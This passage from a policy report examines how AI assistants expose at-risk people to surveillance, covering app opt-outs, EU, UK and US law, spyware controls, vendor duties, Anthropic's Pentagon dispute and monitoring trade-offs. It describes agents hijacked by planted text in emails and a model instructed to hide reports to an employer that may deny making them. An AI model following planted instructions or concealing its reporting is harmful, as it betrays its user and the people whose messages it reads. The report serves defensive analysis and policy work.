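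Letting apps block agents could hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. Signal could shut out the assistant that reads Iris's screen for her. Companies could also refuse agents for commercial reasons. The Record reported in November that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. As a reasonable compromise, an app could refuse agents by default but let its user allow one named tool, after warning that this exposes other people's messages too.

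EFF asked for something more modest in its Encrypt It Already campaign, which launched in January and was covered in MacRumors' *Apple Called Out in New 'Encrypt It Already' Campaign* (2026). Eight of its nine demands concern end-to-end encryption, such as turning it on by default for WhatsApp backups and offering it for Android backups. These also matter to people at risk, because a company that can read someone's backup can hand it over. In the ninth, EFF asks Apple and Google to let users block AI access to individual apps.

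In October, Apple added an iPhone setting that lets users choose apps Siri may not read, which EFF welcomed in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026). The setting also covers search and suggestions, and it stops Siri from answering questions about an excluded app's screen (*The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, 2026). Macs have the same setting, and Signal's only advice to Mac users is to use it. Gemini has no per-app setting. Android users can turn off its automatic screen reading only for all apps at once, and they can still ask it about the screen manually.

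Apple's setting is an improvement, but the user has to know about it and turn it on. Signal's opt-out would protect people who have never opened Siri's settings, including the other members of a group chat.

The operating-system makers have said little in public about Signal's demands. None of them immediately answered questions for *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'* (Starks, 2026), and Google and Microsoft later declined to comment to Smalley. But Whittaker writes that she is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are talking to Signal about the problem.

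### What the law already requires

The EU, Britain and the United States mostly apply general laws on privacy, product security and consumer protection to agents. The table lists the rules that most directly affect people at risk.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (the GDPR) | May 25, 2018 | Companies must collect only the personal data they need, limit its use by default and delete it when they no longer need it. They must tell people about breaches that put them at high risk. | Governments can restrict these rights for national security. |
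| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules | September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and inform affected users. | Flaws that nobody is known to have exploited |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | December 11, 2027 | Products must have secure default settings and record relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for the user. | Standards and regulators still have to settle how this applies to agents. |
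| EU AI Act, disclosure rules | August 2, 2026 | Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. | An agent that reads a contact's messages without replying |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Originally August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for many uses. | Employers must tell workers before using certain AI systems to monitor them. | Systems used only for national security |
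| UK product security rules | April 29, 2024 | Makers of phones and many other connected products must say how long they will provide security updates. | What an assistant may read |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | 1938, for deceptive practices | Companies must not deceive consumers, for instance with false privacy promises. | Companies that promise very little |

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products sold in the EU, offers the most to someone whose agent has been hijacked. A manufacturer now has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It also has to tell affected users about the flaw and anything they can do about it. But this depends on the manufacturer knowing of a real attack, so a discovery like EchoLeak, with no known attacks, would not trigger the duty. It is also unclear whether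 a model's general tendency to follow planted text counts as a flaw that a manufacturer has to report.

The act's later product rules come closest to requiring the logs that investigators now lack. They mention recording access to data, which could include an agent opening a message, but a regulator might accept a much less detailed log.

Data protection law covers the people whose messages appear in someone else's assistant, as well as its user. But a correspondent who doesn't know about the assistant can't object to it, and companies don't have to tell such people individually if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

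These European laws give much less protection against a state that coerces an agent. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for national security. The law may therefore protect a ministry clerk better from an overzealous personnel department than from the security service.

American law gives voluntary promises some force. If a company says its agent never stores messages but the agent does, the Federal Trade Commission can take action for deception. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, which may partly explain why documentation is so poor.

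### Why the rules on spyware don't reach an assistant

Governments have tried to restrain the spyware trade through export controls, sanctions and lawsuits. EU export rules in force since September 2021 cover products specially designed for covert surveillance of people. The United States put NSO and Candiru on a trade blacklist in November 2021 and added Intellexa in 2023. In 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder and several linked companies.

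Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on international standards for commercial hacking tools. It produced a voluntary code for governments in April 2025. By late November 2026 it had also produced guidelines for the industry, CyberScoop reported.

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO had more direct consequences. A US judge found in December 2024 that NSO had broken anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, and a jury later awarded about $168 million. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. Even so, WhatsApp reported disrupting further NSO-linked attempts in June 2026.

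None of these rules covers an ordinary assistant. The export rules don't apply to Siri AI because Apple didn't design it for covert surveillance. Sanctions apply only to listed people and companies. Anti-hacking laws apply to access without permission, and an agent's user has given it permission. A state or contractor that hijacked the agent could break those laws, as NSO did, but the agent's vendor would normally be another victim.

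A company that sold governments a tool for hijacking AI assistants would be in much the same business as the spyware maker NSO. Existing export rules could plausibly cover that tool, and the countries in the Pall Mall Process could say so now, before a market for such tools develops. Treating every assistant as spyware would be a mistake, because it would put export controls on products that hundreds of millions of people use to answer mail.

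### Nine things a vendor could do

Critics' demands and the gaps in the evidence suggest nine duties that vendors could accept. They serve different purposes, and one of them does not close any route of surveillance.

| Duty | Route it narrows | Cost or limit | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep access to messages and screens off by default | Hijacking, orders to the vendor and exposure through contacts | The assistant is less useful until people set it up. | EU law points this way. Products vary. |
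| Let apps refuse agents | Screen reading, and exposure through contacts | Could shut out accessibility tools and competitors | Apple gives users a choice. Signal wants one for developers. |
| Give users a log of what the agent did | Undetected hijacking, and use of a seized phone | The log is another sensitive record. | EU product rules may require part of this from December 2027. |
| Show users the deployer's instructions | Secret reporting by an employer, school or agency | Could reveal legitimate security checks | Campaigners want this. EU law may require some notice at work. |
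| Warn users whom attackers have targeted | Continuing harm from a hijacking | False alarms, and attackers may learn what gave them away | Companies warn about spyware. EU law covers exploited flaws. |
| Keep records for a short time | Legal orders and seizure | Destroys evidence of earlier attacks | Some vendors offer a setting. EU law sets only a general limit. |
| Let outsiders verify the software | Secret changes to the agent | Expensive, and may miss a change to one account's instructions | Apple does this for its protected servers. |
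| Publish counts of government demands | None | Cheap, but says little about one person | OpenAI and Anthropic do this voluntarily. |
| Publish a policy on orders to alter an agent | Coercion through the vendor | May cost the vendor a market | OpenAI's published policy on government requests concerns the disclosure of data. |

Keeping access off by default probably does the most good for the effort involved, because it protects people who never look at their settings. In the earlier example of a chat with twenty other people, a default that cut the share of agent users from one in twenty to one in a hundred would lower the chance of exposure from about 64% to about 18%. The reduction would be smaller if an assistant kept asking for access until people gave in.

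A vendor that shows users their deployer's instructions should display them in the interface, because a model told to hide its reports may deny making them. A notice in the ministry clerk's mail window saying that her employer receives reports on certain subjects would be much harder to fake, provided the vendor controlled that window. A ministry that built its own interface could leave the notice out.

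Companies' counts of government requests would be more useful if they gave separate figures for demands for agent records, demands for names and email addresses, and orders to change software. But secrecy rules may prevent this. American law, for example, lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges.

A policy on orders to alter an agent should cover secret changes to one person's agent, because the victim has almost no chance of noticing them. The vendor could promise to challenge such orders and to withdraw a feature before secretly weakening it. It could also make the promise harder to break by publishing a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions and having each phone check for it, much as iPhones check the software on Apple's protected servers. This would slow urgent fixes and make it harder to test changes on a few users at a time. The check would also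 have to account for the notes an agent keeps about each user, which differ from user to user and could hide an instruction.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States shows what a vendor can lose by refusing a government. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

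In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the dates that followed from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and set a deadline of February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

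Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the label was normally applied to American adversaries such as China and that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Courts have since reached different results on two designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had used a different law for each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further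 review.

The government argued that Anthropic might manipulate its models to undermine military work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models once the military runs them in classified settings, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. If that is right, Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance depended on the military keeping to the contract.

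The ban would also have done little for most people in this report. It covered only mass surveillance of Americans, so it would not have protected a Serbian student, an exiled Kenyan filmmaker or an American reporter who was watched individually. The contract governed how the military used Claude to analyse data it had obtained, and gave Claude's users no extra protection from orders to hand over their own chats.

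The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers when Anthropic refused. A state that wants the records in Iris's assistant can't, because only that assistant's vendor has them. A vendor's refusal could therefore protect a particular user better than Anthropic's refusal protected Americans in general, although a court could still order the vendor to comply.

### When monitoring for attacks creates new records

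Detecting that an agent is following planted text requires checking what the agent read and what it did next. If the vendor keeps the results, a state can demand them. Iris could learn from this monitoring that someone had hijacked her assistant, but her government could also use it to get a copy of her conversations.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal and now runs a private chatbot called Confer, made the broader objection in an interview published on November 25, 2026. He said AI companies were building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He described a system that scores everything users do for "badness" and sends the worst of it to human reviewers. He said people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private, but that it is really a huge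 group chat.

He has a product to sell, but the problem exists even if he is wrong about the companies' motives. Suppose a monitor flags one session in a thousand, and the vendor keeps only flagged sessions. For someone with 20 sessions a day, the vendor would keep about seven a year instead of 7,300. A reporter who covers terrorism might set off the monitor in one session in twenty, so with the same usage the vendor would keep 365. These rates are invented, but people at risk often write about the subjects a misuse filter looks for.

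Companies also have a good case for being able to read users' chats. If OpenAI had been unable to read any, it would probably have missed the user tied to Chinese law enforcement who used its product to edit reports on harassing dissidents. Monitoring users therefore sometimes protects dissidents from a government that is using the same product, but it also means the company can read the dissidents' chats.

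Marlinspike would monitor the models instead. Laboratories would train narrow models, each to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general models. Some of this could happen before release, without using users' data. Catching a hijacking as it happens is harder, because the narrow model would have to see the same messages as the agent it was checking. But it could run on the phone or on a protected server and report only that the agent had followed an instruction in an email. Monitoring would do little about a police officer who asks a well-behaved model to edit a report on dissidents, because the problem there is the user.

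The conflict is sharper for warnings. If an assistant had 100 million users and a check wrongly flagged one in a million of them each day, it would produce 36,500 false alarms a year. If the check also caught 1,000 real hijackings, fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct, and people would soon ignore them. Vendor staff could weed out the false alarms by reading the flagged sessions, but they would then be reading the messages of people who were never attacked.

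The vendor could ask the user first. Iris could get a notice on her phone that her assistant may have followed someone else's instruction, and decide whether to send that session to the vendor or to an outside laboratory. She would have to understand the request and answer it before the record expired. The vendor would also see fewer attacks than if it collected everything, and might miss signs of a campaign against many people.

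Vendors can also keep a record of the agent's actions separate from the messages it read. An analyst could learn a lot from an entry showing that an email had caused the assistant to open Signal and contact an unfamiliar website, even without the text of the email or any Signal messages. The phone could encrypt this log so that the vendor couldn't read it, as Google's Intrusion Logging does for other phone events. It would carry the same risk as Google's log if police forced the owner to unlock the phone.

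An exile whose government can't reach her has good reason to keep such a log for a year, while someone who expects to be arrested next week may be right to turn it off.
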